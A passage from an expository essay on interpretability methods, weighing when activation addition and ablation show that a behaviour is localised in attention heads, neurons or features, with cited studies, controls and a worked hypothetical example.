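Function vectors come closest to meeting that condition. Given a prompt such as "big: small, hot: cold, early:", a language model can work out from the examples that it should give opposites, and answer "late". Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring information about the task to the last token of the prompt. Their method has four steps:

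1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show a consistent relationship.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head over many tasks, and keep the set $A$ of heads with the largest average rise.

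The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs,

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t},$$

where $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on correct prompts for the task. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept 10. They then added $v_t$ at the last token in layer 9 of 28, both on shuffled prompts and on prompts with no examples at all.

| What they added | Accuracy with shuffled examples | Accuracy with no examples |
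|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average activation of a whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The figures are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and capital cities. They cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

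These results largely avoid the objection that the specificity came from the vector. Each vector that Subramani and colleagues fitted to a single sentence could encode the whole sentence. But one antonym vector has to produce a different answer for each new word, so the answers must come from the model, and the vector supplies only the choice of task. Its effect fell sharply in late layers, as one would expect if later components have to find the antonym. Todd and colleagues therefore located a signal for which task to perform, not the model's knowledge of antonyms.

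### Removing the heads that supply it

The addition shows that the chosen heads' output contains enough information to start the task, but not that the model needs those heads when it has real examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether models need them, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences by copying. (The name is unrelated to inducing a behaviour.) Many researchers had thought induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, starting with those that scored highest for one mechanism or the other. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over all the tasks and so removes information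 about which task the model is doing. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure the damage, and they ablated random heads for comparison.

Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and the gap widened in larger models. Zeroing the heads' outputs or replacing them with those of random other heads led to the same conclusion. But ablating induction heads also lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did, so at this stage both kinds of head seemed to matter.

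The two groups of heads resemble each other, which made their effects hard to separate. In seven of the 12 models no head was in the top 2% for both mechanisms, yet function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated each ablation but spared the top heads from the other group. Ablating induction heads this way lowered accuracy in models above a billion parameters about as much as ablating random heads did, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from the few that also behaved like function-vector heads.

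The effect of ablation depended on how in-context learning was measured as well as on which heads were removed. Earlier work had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two groups of heads thus show something like a double dissociation between two abilities that researchers had both called in-context learning.

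Yin and Steinhardt also added function vectors in their 12 models, so both tests were run on the same heads. In most of the models, adding the vector recovered most of the accuracy lost when the examples were shuffled. These models belong in the top-left cell, and there is a good case for calling the heads carriers, because the vector consisted of the heads' ordinary output.

The addition is an easier test to pass than the ablation. Shuffled examples still show what kind of answer is needed, such as a single French word, so the vector has to supply only part of the information about the task. In GPT-J, adding the average activation of a whole layer raised accuracy to 79.5% on shuffled prompts but to only 9.5% with no examples. The heads were also selected because they raised the probability of the right answer when their outputs were patched into shuffled prompts, which makes the addition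 more likely to succeed. This selection gives the ablations less of an advantage, because they used separate tasks and tested the effect of disabling the heads.

### A double result that isn't one

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) claim a similar double result for language. When a prompt leaves the choice of language open, Llama 3 8B usually begins writing in English. Their method, Neural FOXP2, is meant to change that default to Hindi or Spanish.

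They trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer and gave every feature two scores. One measures how much more active the feature is on Hindi text than on English text with the same meaning. The other measures how much the model's preference for Hindi rises when they increase the feature slightly. They multiplied the two scores, kept the highest-ranking features, and called them "language neurons", although they are features and not single neurons. Their edit, applied in a band of early to middle layers, pushes these features towards their typical values on Hindi text and weakens an English component.

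The metric was the probability of Hindi tokens minus the probability of English tokens over the first three tokens of the reply. Without the edit, it was −0.55.

| Intervention | Change in the Hindi-minus-English measure |
|---|---|
| Full edit | +0.85 |
| Chosen features, without the fitted directions | +0.54 |
| Instruction to answer in Hindi | +0.32 |
| Same edit in other layers | +0.21 |
| Same edit on as many random features | +0.06 |

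The edit moved the model from favouring English to favouring Hindi, and a Spanish version did almost as well (+0.82). Editing random features had little effect, but that comparison has the same weakness that Wang and Veitch found in the work on truthfulness heads. Saha and colleagues selected their features partly for raising the quantity they were measuring, and did not put the same effort into finding a good edit for the random features.

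The ablation is weaker evidence still. Saha and colleagues ran the edit while holding the chosen features at zero, and they report that the gain disappeared. But the edit acts only through those features, so zeroing them would cancel it regardless of what they do in the unedited model. To test whether the features are required, a researcher would have to zero them in an unedited model that is writing Hindi and see whether it stops. The paper's main results table also has no row for the ablation, and the text describes several of the controls by what they "should" show. The evidence therefore supports calling the features a control point for the default language, but it doesn't settle which column of the table they belong in.

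### When ablation works and addition doesn't

One of Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models, Pythia 2.8B, falls in the bottom-left cell. Ablating its function-vector heads lowered accuracy, as in the other models, but adding the function vector did not recover the accuracy lost on shuffled prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head size may be responsible. Each head in Pythia 2.8B outputs 80 numbers before a matrix maps them into the residual stream, while heads in other models of similar size output 128. I doubt this explanation because the heads in GPT-2 XL, another model in their set, output only 64, and the vector worked there. Head size relative to the whole model doesn't explain it either, because Pythia 6.9B has relatively smaller heads than Pythia 2.8B, with about 2.5 times as many parameters but heads only 1.6 times as large.

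Yin and Steinhardt may have used the wrong strength or layer, since they added the vector at a single layer, a third of the way through each model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out that a function vector comes from a small subset of heads and can have a small norm relative to the activation it is added to. They searched every layer, strengths from 0.5 to 64, and sets of 2 to 1,024 heads, in up to 36 models from 14 families. Function vectors still gave highly variable results. Across the three steering methods they tested, several model families showed no improvement after tuning, or got worse. Poor tuning may explain the failure in Pythia 2.8B, but it's unlikely to explain all the failures.

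Another possibility is an AND-like arrangement, in which the chosen heads supply only some of the signals that the later layers depend on. Llama 2 7B shows a mild version of this among its heads. Patching in even the best heads one at a time raised the probability of the right answer relatively little, but adding the output of the top 2% together recovered most of the accuracy, and ablating them together lowered accuracy. Nobody has shown that this explains the result in Pythia 2.8B, where even the combined output was not enough.

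### Behaviours that resist addition

Some behaviours are hard to induce by activation addition even though the model can produce them. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. They added a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the replies showed it. They also asked for each behaviour in an ordinary prompt.

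| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A prompt alone produced a convincing Marie Curie, so the model has what it needs to imitate her despite the low score for steering. Bas and Novak infer that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge that isn't already active in the context. The function vector for capital cities is evidence against this as a general rule, because it made models recall a different fact for each country. A more modest explanation is that imitating Marie Curie requires many things (biography, manner of speaking, field of expertise), and one vector at one layer supplied too few of them.

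The division into types is also not very firm. When Bas and Novak varied the strength of the vectors, stock characters and style cues peaked higher than personality traits, roughly the reverse of the order in the table. Public figures did worst in both analyses.

The separation between positive and negative examples didn't predict how well steering worked either. Across all 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between that separation and the steering score. A clear difference between two sets of examples therefore doesn't guarantee that adding the difference will change what the model writes.

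The strength of an intervention can make one outcome look like another. As Bas and Novak increased the strength, the behaviour usually became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then faded, while the replies became less coherent throughout. A researcher who tests only a large strength may therefore wrongly conclude that addition fails. Incoherence can also make subtraction look more successful than it is. If subtracting a formality vector makes the replies incoherent, they will also stop being formal.

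Bas and Novak pushed the model only towards each behaviour, with strengths from 1 to 20, so their experiment doesn't compare pushing up with pushing down. They cite a study of prompting by Miehling and colleagues, who found that a model is often easier to steer one way than the other along the same dimension. If activation steering behaves similarly, some results that look like the bottom-left cell could be due to the model's score before steering. For example, if a model's replies already score 95 out of 100 for politeness, adding a politeness vector can raise the score by at most 5, while subtracting it can lower the score by up to 95. The researcher would see subtraction work and addition fail, even if later layers respond equally to both. Starting from prompts that give a score near 50 would remove this problem. Any remaining asymmetry would more likely reflect how the network uses the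 signal, for example if the signal has already passed a threshold.

### When addition works and ablation does little

The result in the top-right cell has two common explanations. The site may be a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use for the task, as was apparently true of the MLP that Makelov and colleagues studied. Or the site may contribute to the task, but redundancy or self-repair makes up for its loss, as was likely true of the monkeys that could still judge motion with LIP silenced.

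The *sentiment neuron* shows why a researcher needs more than an addition to choose between these explanations. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly the same as the next character. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, in this case in 4,096 units.

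The team then trained a classifier on those units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favours using few units. The classifier relied heavily on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, this unit's values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier given all 4,096 units.

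Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at one value while the network wrote new reviews. At +1 it wrote sentences like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, sentences like "A waste of time and money," though some of the negative reviews also contained praise. They present randomly sampled reviews rather than a score, but the difference is easy to see. The unit can be used to control sentiment, and its ordinary activity tracks sentiment closely.

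The gap of only 0.58 points between the two classifiers shows that the other 4,095 units add little to what this unit already provides. Radford and colleagues suggest that the unit therefore represents almost everything the network retains about sentiment, but the gap would also be small if the other units held the same information. In that case, the network would still have the information after the unit was removed.

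The two readings predict different results for an ablation. If the unit holds nearly all the information, a classifier trained on the remaining units should do badly, and a network with the unit fixed at a neutral value should fail to maintain the tone of a review. If the information is redundant, both should perform about as well as before. The two predictions need separate tests because a classifier may find information about sentiment in the remaining units that the network never uses when it writes. The unit would then be dispensable for classifying reviews but not for writing them. Fixing the unit at +1 or −1 doesn't test either prediction, so the result places the unit in the top row of the table but doesn't determine its column.

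### Steering and lesions in 17 models

Most of the cases above come from one model or a few. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ran both steering and lesion tests in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered concepts such as Paris but lesioned neurons selective for a language, so the results don't place any one target in the table. The results do show how much each test depends on the researcher's choices.

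For steering, they used 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. To pass the test, the Paris direction had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length because the same raw strength disturbs some models more than others. The steering effect was significant at every scale.

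The share of concepts that passed the three-part test was less stable. In five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues first fixed the layer and strength by hand, and between 25% and 88% of concepts passed. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, between 71% and 100% passed. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 25% to 79%. The two analyses also differ in other respects, so the gap doesn't reflect this choice alone. Still, all five models did best about four-fifths of the way through their layers, while the hand-picked layer was two-thirds of the way through. Someone who tested only the hand-picked layer would have recorded many additions as failures because they were tried at the wrong layer.

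Wu and colleagues also tried to induce concepts by holding the individual neurons most selective for them at high values. This damaged the model's output without producing the concepts, even though directions across many neurons did produce them. The sentiment neuron behaved differently, possibly because its network was trained only on product reviews, where tone matters in almost every sentence. A general language model has to represent far more concepts. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical networks on product reviews and on general text.

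Each ablation set to zero the top fraction of neurons ranked by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions in a language. The effect was measured by how much worse the model became at predicting 44 Chinese and 44 English sentences. Ablating Chinese-selective neurons hurt prediction of Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating English-selective neurons hurt prediction of English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed the full double dissociation.

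The failure in the other 12 doesn't mean that they lack language-specific neurons. In Llama 3.1 70B, the extra damage to the targeted language was 8.8 for the Chinese lesion and −4.2 for the English one, meaning that ablating "English" neurons hurt Chinese more. Both figures would follow if Chinese were simply easier to disrupt. Let $s$ be the extra damage that each lesion does to its own language, and let $f$ be the extra damage that Chinese suffers from either lesion. Then

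$$s + f = 8.8, \qquad s - f = -4.2,$$

which gives $s = 2.3$ and $f = 6.5$. On this reading, both lesions are selective, but the fragility of Chinese hides the selectivity of the English one. The calculation assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same for both lesions, which may not be true. Wu and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on the exact split. They added the two figures, which cancels any shared fragility, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models.

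But fragility can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern changed when Wu and colleagues chose the neurons differently. In nine models, they ranked neurons by how much more active each was in one language than in the other, ignoring its effect on predictions. English selectivity was now significant in seven of the nine, while Chinese selectivity, which had been significant in every model, was not significant in two. A neuron can be very active on English text without affecting what the model predicts, so the two rankings select different neurons. It remains unexplained why the more active ones give a clearer result for English and a less reliable one for Chinese.

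## Which controls make either result evidence for localisation?

Wu and colleagues' pass rates for steering varied with choices that a researcher could have made after seeing the results, and so did the language their ablations affected. The controls below guard against this and the other errors described so far. Their order matters because some cannot be added once the experiment is over.

| Control | Error it excludes |
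|---|---|
| State the sense of localisation first | Claiming a carrier on evidence for a control point |
| Fix the site before fitting the edit | Presenting the best of many sites as if it were the only one |
| Try random directions of equal length | Crediting a direction with what any push of that size would do |
| Fit edits at random sites with equal effort | Crediting a site with what fitting can achieve anywhere |
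| Keep the strength within the natural range | Replacing a signal that normally comes from elsewhere |
| Compare with whole-state patching | Crediting the site with what the edit supplied |
| Change the answer format | Mistaking a preference for an answer label for the behaviour |
| Measure off-target effects | Mistaking a general change for a specific one |

Most of these controls have a counterpart for ablation. The researcher removes random directions instead of adding them, and ablates the same number of random components at the same depth instead of fitting edits at random sites.

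The first two controls are easy to apply. If a researcher writes down that layer 12 is a *carrier* of formality, she commits herself to testing the layer's ordinary activity, because a successful addition alone is not enough to support that claim. If she needs data to find the site, she can choose it with one set of prompts and test it on another.

### Random directions of equal length

Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. Random vectors can be used as a control to measure how much of an effect is due to this general disruption. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that it can account for much of a measured effect. They were looking for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 3 4B that distinguish the model's default assistant voice from characters it plays or writes about.

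They steered with each feature, upwards and downwards, on 12 prompts and generated three replies each time, for a total of 72 replies per feature. A second language model compared these with unsteered replies, described the most coherent change, and listed the replies that showed it. The replies were grouped by prompt type and steering direction, which gave six groups of 12. A feature passed if at least two groups each had 10 or more replies that showed the change.

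When the team drew 50 random directions at each of three layers and scaled them to match real features, 36 passed this test at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. The selected features had all passed too, so passing alone can't distinguish them from random directions. The selected features differed from the random directions in the kind of effect they had.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
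|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| No single clear effect: random / selected | 69% / 26% | 77% / 26% | 85% / 21% |
| More vivid storytelling: random / selected | 0% / 25% | 3% / 16% | 0% / 15% |
| Assistant-like behaviour: random / selected | 0% / 7% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 1% |

(All rows after the first are shares of the directions or features that passed.)

Danilov and colleagues stress that no random direction brought out the assistant in a character. This is weaker evidence than the storytelling result, because the effect is rare even among selected features, at 8 of 108 in layer 9. If random directions produced it at the same rate, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the 36 did. The corresponding chance is 51% at layer 17 and 81% at layer 22, so the effect's absence at those layers shows very little. For storytelling at layer 9, the corresponding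 chance is about 1 in 30,000.

The pass rate for random directions was probably so high because the judging model chose its description after reading the replies, and most visible changes fit some description. A stricter test would choose the description using half of the replies, then count how many of the others match it. Two human annotators largely agreed with the judge's verdicts, but this doesn't solve the problem because they were checking whether the described effect was present. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a separate question from whether the effect is specific to the feature.

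The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the team steered only with selected features that were active often enough and in the right settings, but did not require this of the random directions. Random features from the same autoencoder would be a closer match. The team used 40 such features in another test, which measured how far steering moved the model's activations from "assistant" towards "character". They also subtracted the movement expected just because a feature's direction points partly along the axis of measurement.

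### Random sites with equal effort

Random directions test the vector. To test the site, the researcher repeats the whole procedure at $n$ random sites, with the same data, the same training and the same search over strengths. She counts the number $k$ that do at least as well as her candidate and calculates

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}.$$

The added ones count the candidate among the sites, so $p$ is never zero. If the candidate were just another random site, $p$ would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

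Suppose a fitted edit at her chosen head works as well as editing the whole model. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, edits at 5 of 24 random heads did too, so

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{24 + 1} = 0.24.$$

A random head would do this well too often for the result to distinguish her head from the others. The lowest possible $p$ also depends on the number of random sites. It is 0.04 with 24 sites, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

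The formula assumes that she chose the candidate without using these results. If she fits edits at 25 sites and calls the best one her candidate, $k$ is 0 and $p$ is 0.04 however large or small the effects are. The random sites should also match the candidate in size and depth, or the comparison may only show that middle layers are easier to steer from than late ones. A low $p$ means that the site is an unusually good control point for this kind of edit, but not necessarily a carrier.

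Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, compared ways of choosing which attention heads to steer, and put equal effort into tuning each. To find heads for writing in verse, they ran a model on a request for prose, patched in one head's output from a request for verse, and measured how much more likely this made the verse reply relative to the prose one. They ranked all heads this way, using 50 pairs of prompts per task. Then they steered at the top-ranked heads, at heads chosen by probes, and at random heads. For each way of choosing heads, they used the same three steering methods, one of them trained, and searched over the same 10 steering strengths and 12 numbers of heads.

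They report that heads chosen by patching beat both alternatives, with a consistent advantage over probes when they steered only a small share of the heads. So random sites don't always do as well as chosen ones. Random sites may have done as well in Wang and Veitch's experiments partly because the edits could draw on every head in a layer to set their strength.

Random sets can also beat chosen ones when the sites are features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined the common practice of ranking sparse-autoencoder features by a statistical score and steering with the top 100. In Gemma 2 2B, they kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150, repeating this 32 times. Success varied between sets, and some of these mixtures beat the original top 100. If two of the 32 did, $p$ would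 be 3/33, or 0.09.

The ranking still has some use. In a related test on making text less toxic, mixtures of top-ranked and random features had success rates 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points lower than the standard selection across all four ranking methods. A high rank makes a feature more likely to be useful, but it's poor evidence that the model's control over toxicity lies in those particular features. The mixtures in both tests included top-ranked features, so neither test shows how a wholly random set would do.

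A comparison with random sites is hard to interpret without the unsteered score. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports a score of 83.96 for steering chosen units in Gemma 2 9B and 79.08 for steering random ones. If the unsteered model scored 79, steering random units had almost no effect, but if it scored 70, steering them produced about two-thirds of the gain from steering the chosen units.

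### Natural strength and whole-state patching

The researcher finds the natural range by recording the activation's component along the vector at her site on many formal prompts. She chooses a strength that keeps the edited activation's component within, say, the middle 90% of those values. This prevents one strong signal from making up for a missing one, as it did in the AND circuit. The edited activation as a whole can still be unnatural.

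Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted double each feature's peak activation to make the effects easy to read, and they describe steering as an off-distribution intervention. Their labels therefore describe what a feature does when steered this strongly, which may differ from what it does at ordinary activation levels.

Whole-state patching then estimates what the site passes on by itself. But a site may matter only in combination with others, like one input to an AND circuit. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore patched each site both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and used whichever gave the site the larger effect. This check would still miss effects that need three or more parts together.

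The same reference is useful when an edit removes a behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to suppress harmful behaviour may do so through a route the network doesn't normally use, leaving the ordinary route in place. The behaviour would then disappear in tests without the edit having located its cause.

### Relabelled answers

A direction can pass all of these controls and still do something other than what its name suggests. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using a dataset of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified each situation by choosing A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. They then computed difference-in-means directions from the activations just before the answer, for example from situations where the answer was "taboo"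 to ones where it was "expected".

Adding that direction made the model favour C over A. It may have shifted the model's answer towards "expected", or only towards the letter C. To find out which, Gao and colleagues kept the direction, layer and strength fixed and changed what the letters stood for. If A now means "expected", adding the direction should make the model favour A if the direction tracks meaning, but still favour C if it tracks the old letter.

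| What A, B and C meant in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (the original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The figures are changes in the log-probability of the favoured answer relative to the other, averaged over models and answer pairs, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length. With the original labels, the two explanations predict the same result. After relabelling, steering mostly followed the old letters. In the last two rows, where no answer kept its letter, steering pushed slightly away from the intended meaning.

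Random directions couldn't have exposed this, because they don't favour the old letters either. Comparing the direction with random ones shows that its effect is unusual, but not which function it is specific to.

Gao and colleagues then tested what the directions' effects depended on by combining the six labellings with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for 108 conditions. A direction built to favour C also favoured Z and 3, though less strongly, wherever those labels appeared in the list. Its effect therefore depended more on the label being third in its sequence than on the specific letter or the row. In this larger test, the label still mattered more than the meaning in three of the models, but the meaning mattered more in Qwen.

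The effect also varied by layer. Halfway through the network, the shift towards the old label was only about half the size of the shift towards the meaning. Three-quarters of the way through, the shift towards the old label had more than tripled and the shift towards the meaning had disappeared. Computing the direction at the end of the description, before the answer options appeared in the prompt, removed 98.3% of the effect. A component with only 15.4% of the direction's squared length, chosen because the label scores were sensitive to it, kept 96.3% of the effect.

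The site three-quarters of the way through the models' layers mostly controls which answer label they choose. A researcher who had tested only the original labels might have concluded that models judge social norms there.

The result varies by model and dataset. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, steering followed the labels in three models and the meaning in Qwen. On a third dataset, of actions labelled bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning under all five relabellings. Neither outcome is safe to assume, so the test is worth running each time.

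Another check is to replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in both formats on two Llama 2 models. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on open-ended replies (−0.13, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy direction made open-ended replies more sycophantic but did not raise the multiple-choice score.

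### Off-target effects

A vector that makes the letters a model writes more formal may also make them longer, gloomier or less relevant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that researchers can report a large effect on the target without measuring whether it was selective. It describes a benchmark that scores each steered text for presence of the concept, fluency and instruction following, then combines the three scores with a harmonic mean. A low score on any of them lowers the combined score, so incoherent text can't score well. Stronger steering reduced instruction following for every method in the benchmark.

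Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly had a model judge relevance and fluency as well as the target behaviour. These scores detect general damage, but not whether an unrelated concept changed along with the target. To detect such a change, the researcher has to choose other concepts in advance, such as pessimism or politeness, and measure them too.

### Inducing upstream and blocking

The two interventions also work together in a single test. The researcher induces the behaviour at an earlier layer, disables the candidate, and checks whether the induced behaviour disappears. This takes four runs. With invented scores for formality, they might go as follows:

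1. With no intervention, the model scores 2.0.
2. With a vector added at layer 8, it scores 6.0.
3. With the candidate heads in layer 12 ablated, it scores 1.5.
4. With both interventions, it scores 2.5.

The vector adds 4.0 to the score when the heads are intact and 1.0 when they are ablated, so the ablation blocks 75% of its effect. Run 3 is needed because the ablation lowers the score by itself. The researcher should also repeat runs 3 and 4 with random heads ablated instead, since general damage to the network could block the effect too.

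*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) ablated directions rather than heads. The study steered how models described their own attitude to risk, then ablated twelve "shortcut" directions from the activations. This largely abolished the steering effect, leaving a median of −0.11 of it, compared with 0.99 after ablating twelve random directions. The study suggests that processes shared across self-report answers contributed to the effect. Blocking a steering effect can therefore weaken a claim about what a vector controls, as well as support a claim about where it acts.

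A positive result shows that the induced behaviour depends on the candidate heads. These heads may carry the vector's signal, or they may supply a constant second input that the behaviour also needs, as in an AND circuit. Freezing the heads at their unsteered outputs distinguishes these cases because it blocks a signal carried through them but preserves a constant input. Neither version shows that ordinary formality depends on the same heads, so the researcher should repeat the test with a natural cause, such as activity patched in at layer 8 from a formal prompt.

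A negative result doesn't rule the candidate out. A vector added to the residual stream can reach later layers without passing through the heads in layer 12. Even if the researcher adds it at an earlier token, heads in later layers can read it from there. Backup heads may also take over, or the vector may take a different route than a formal prompt does.

Statistical *mediation analysis* is an easier alternative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered a model towards higher confidence, which made it decline to answer less often. The paper then estimated how much steering raised measured confidence, and how strongly measured confidence predicted whether the model would decline. On this estimate, 67.1% of the effect went through confidence. But the calculation assumes that nothing else the steering changed affects both confidence and declining.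 Blocking the change in confidence directly would test that assumption.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher claims that a group of heads in layer 12 carries formality. Formal prompts average 8.0 on her scale and casual ones 2.0. She chose the group before obtaining these hypothetical results.

| Test | Change in formality score |
|---|---|
| Replacing a casual prompt with a formal one | +6.0 |
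| Addition at the most effective strength | +5.1 |
| Whole-state patching of the group | +1.8 |
| Addition at natural strength | +1.5 |
| Level reached by the best 5% of random groups, at natural strength | +0.4 |
| Ablating the group on formal prompts | −1.2 |
| Ablating the group and its known backups | −1.7 |

The group is an unusually good control point. At natural strength it moves the score by 1.5, while 95% of random groups given the same fitting effort move it by less than 0.4. Even if the remaining 5% had all matched the group's effect, $p$ would be only about 0.05.

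The claim that this group of heads carries the formality signal also holds, but the 5.1 points overstate how much it carries. Whole-state patching gives 1.8 points, or 30% of the difference between formal and casual prompts. The other 3.3 points came from adding the vector at more than its natural strength. Adding it at natural strength gives 1.5 points, so most of what the group passes on probably lies along her vector. None of these tests shows that the signal originates in these heads, which may only relay it.

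Removing the group lowers the score by 1.2 points, so the model uses it in ordinary formal writing. But the group isn't required, because the model still scores 6.8 without it and 6.3 when the backups are removed too. It also isn't the only site, because 70% of the difference between the prompts doesn't depend on patching it.

The drop grows from 1.2 to 1.7 points, which looks like self-repair, but confirming this requires ablating the backups alone. If that changes nothing, the backups were hiding 0.5 points of the group's effect. If it causes a 0.5-point drop, the backups contribute separately and the two drops add up.

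She can therefore report that these heads carry a modest share of the formality signal on these prompts, but it would be false to say that formality is localised in them.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Even the modest claim rests on assumptions, for instance that the scale measures formality and not length. Lin and Liu (2026) propose that papers state these assumptions, in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. *Identification* is a term from econometrics for the conditions under which data can answer a causal question. Lin and Liu distinguish it from validation. A large patching effect validates the claim that something changed, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, because the effect could have gone through a dormant or parallel pathway.

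They would require a paper to:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show how sensitive the conclusion is to it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation measure as causal support without separating the two. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so these figures don't estimate how common the problem is. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section in the main text.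 The two coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions at all (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on these counts. Lin and Liu answer the objection that such sections would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should look for real tests, not just a list. In the invented case, the researcher could write: "We assume we have found all the backup heads. If we have missed some, the loss of 1.7 points understates how much the model relies on this group." A reader who doubts the assumption then knows which heads to look for and which number would change.
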